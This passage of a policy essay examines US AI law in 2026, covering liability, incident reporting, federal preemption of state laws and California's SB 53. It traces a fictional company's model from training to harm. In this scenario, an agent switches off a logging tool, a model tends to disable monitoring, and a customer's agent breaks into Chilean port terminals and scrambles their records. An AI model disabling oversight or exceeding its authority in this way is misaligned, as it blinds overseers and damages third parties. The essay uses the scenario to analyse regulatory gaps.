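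Dean Ball makes the opposing case in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*. He argues that America set federal standards for other foundational technologies, such as railways, and largely protected their providers from tort claims over other people's misuse. Providers could still be liable for their own misconduct. That model is reasonable when a customer uses AI to write fraudulent letters, but it fits much less well when an agent breaks into a computer unprompted, because the customer hasn't misused anything.

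Liability can also undercut evaluation. Ramakrishnan worried that a company may avoid looking for dangers because victims could use its findings in court. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

Legislators can encourage companies to report AI incidents without giving them general immunity. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system usually avoid a penalty, and CSIS wants an AI incident database modelled partly on that system. A law could similarly keep a company's voluntary report out of court while letting victims obtain the logs behind it. Protecting the logs too would encourage more reporting, but could leave victims unable to prove their case.

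### When federal law displaces state law

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Bullock says it would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". Amodei objected that ten years was too long for such a fast-moving technology, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, and another attempt at preemption failed later that year.

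President Trump then tried without Congress, issuing a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and restrict some broadband funding to states that had them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order didn't repeal any state law, though losing federal money could still have discouraged states from passing one. By June the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast.

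Later proposals paired limits on state AI laws with federal rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, which combined federal transparency rules and audits with a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development.

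Nobody knows exactly which laws that would cover, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court overturned a Californian ban on selling certain pork because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law already did. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

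Obernolte and Trahan kept the three-year block when they introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Keith (2026) reports the main arguments in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, said conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised the three-year block because it could stop states from responding to new risks, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's argument is weaker for frontier safety, because the state laws closely resemble each other and mostly apply to a few very large companies.

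By December the leading bills had changed direction. Trahan's revision would displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". None of the three bills has passed, so the state laws still stand.

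### One model, from training to damage

Larkfield is a fictional Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue. It trains a model large enough for SB 53 to apply, uses it internally for two months, and then sells it to the public and the American military. A freight company in Chile builds an agent on the model. The table is based on the law in force on 6 December 2026.

| Stage | Who would know | Who could stop it | Who would pay |
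|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Larkfield, and the European Commission if Larkfield plans to sell in the EU | Larkfield | Nobody, since there is no harm yet |
| **Internal use** | Larkfield | Larkfield, or a judge if California found out and sued | Larkfield, if a court penalised it for unsafe testing |
| **Public release** | The public, from Larkfield's own report, and federal testers if Larkfield volunteered | Larkfield, or the Commerce Department through export controls | Larkfield, if it broke SB 53 |
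| **Military use** | Officials with clearance | The Defense Department | Usually nobody, for harm in combat |
| **Losses in Chile** | The victims, then the freight company and Larkfield | The freight company, or Larkfield by closing its account | The freight company first, and perhaps Larkfield |

**Internal use.** In the third week, an agent switches off a logging tool to finish a task faster. Engineers turn the tool back on and continue. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Larkfield decides it doesn't. The company must also send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, so the two months could end before the first summary is due.

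Employees who assess such risks could warn the state, and SB 53 would protect them from retaliation. New York's law doesn't take effect until January, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

**Public release.** Larkfield must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it calls its monitoring reliable and leaves out the logging incident, it may break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fine could reach $1 million, but officials who don't know about the incident have little reason to investigate.

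**Military use.** Defense Department testers then discover that the model tends to switch off monitoring tools. Their results are classified, and no law requires the testers to warn California or Larkfield's other customers. SB 53 doesn't require Larkfield to plan for lawful military uses either.

The freight company's agent breaks into the computers of six port terminals in Chile to get the company's containers unloaded sooner. It switches off the terminals' logs and scrambles their records. The terminals lose $400 million, but nobody is hurt. Like Hugging Face, they are the first to notice the break-in but don't know whose model is responsible.

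Larkfield probably wouldn't have to report the break-ins to California. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable if it kills or injures someone, and property damage counts as catastrophic under the law only above $1 billion.

The terminals can sue the freight company in Chile, but the company has only $30 million, including insurance. To recover the other $370 million from Larkfield, they would need to show that Larkfield owed strangers a duty of care and that scrambled records count as property damage. A California judge might send the case to Chile, though California generally enforces money judgments from fair foreign courts. If the terminals had a one in five chance of recovering the full $370 million, Larkfield would expect to pay $74 million, less than a fifth of the $400 million harm.

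The terminals' best evidence would be the logging incident, because it would show that Larkfield had warning of the fault. The record of the incident is in Larkfield's files, which the terminals can't demand until they have sued.

### Design or political will

At the start, only Larkfield knew about the logging incident. If they had known, an evaluator could have asked for more tests, an insurer could have raised its price, and California could have investigated. Having several restraints gave no more protection than having one, because they all depended on the same missing information.

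Better laws could fix much of this. California could require developers to report near misses and to provide a risk summary before they first use any new model internally. Developers could send copies of their monitoring logs to an outside body as they recorded them, so that no company could later decide which incidents mattered. These changes would need little new technology, though the state would need staff to read the reports.

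Political will also shaped the design, and politicians have become much more willing to support a shutdown power. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required a way to shut models down and yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Newsom's government now recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and putting every major AI company under continuing independent evaluation. Legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

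In Washington, a lack of political will is still the bigger obstacle. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 and at least 259, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

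California can't fill every gap while Congress waits. It could require Larkfield to admit evaluators and report near misses, but it couldn't make the Defense Department share its classified tests. Congress could order the department to warn a developer when it finds a dangerous fault in a model that the public also uses.
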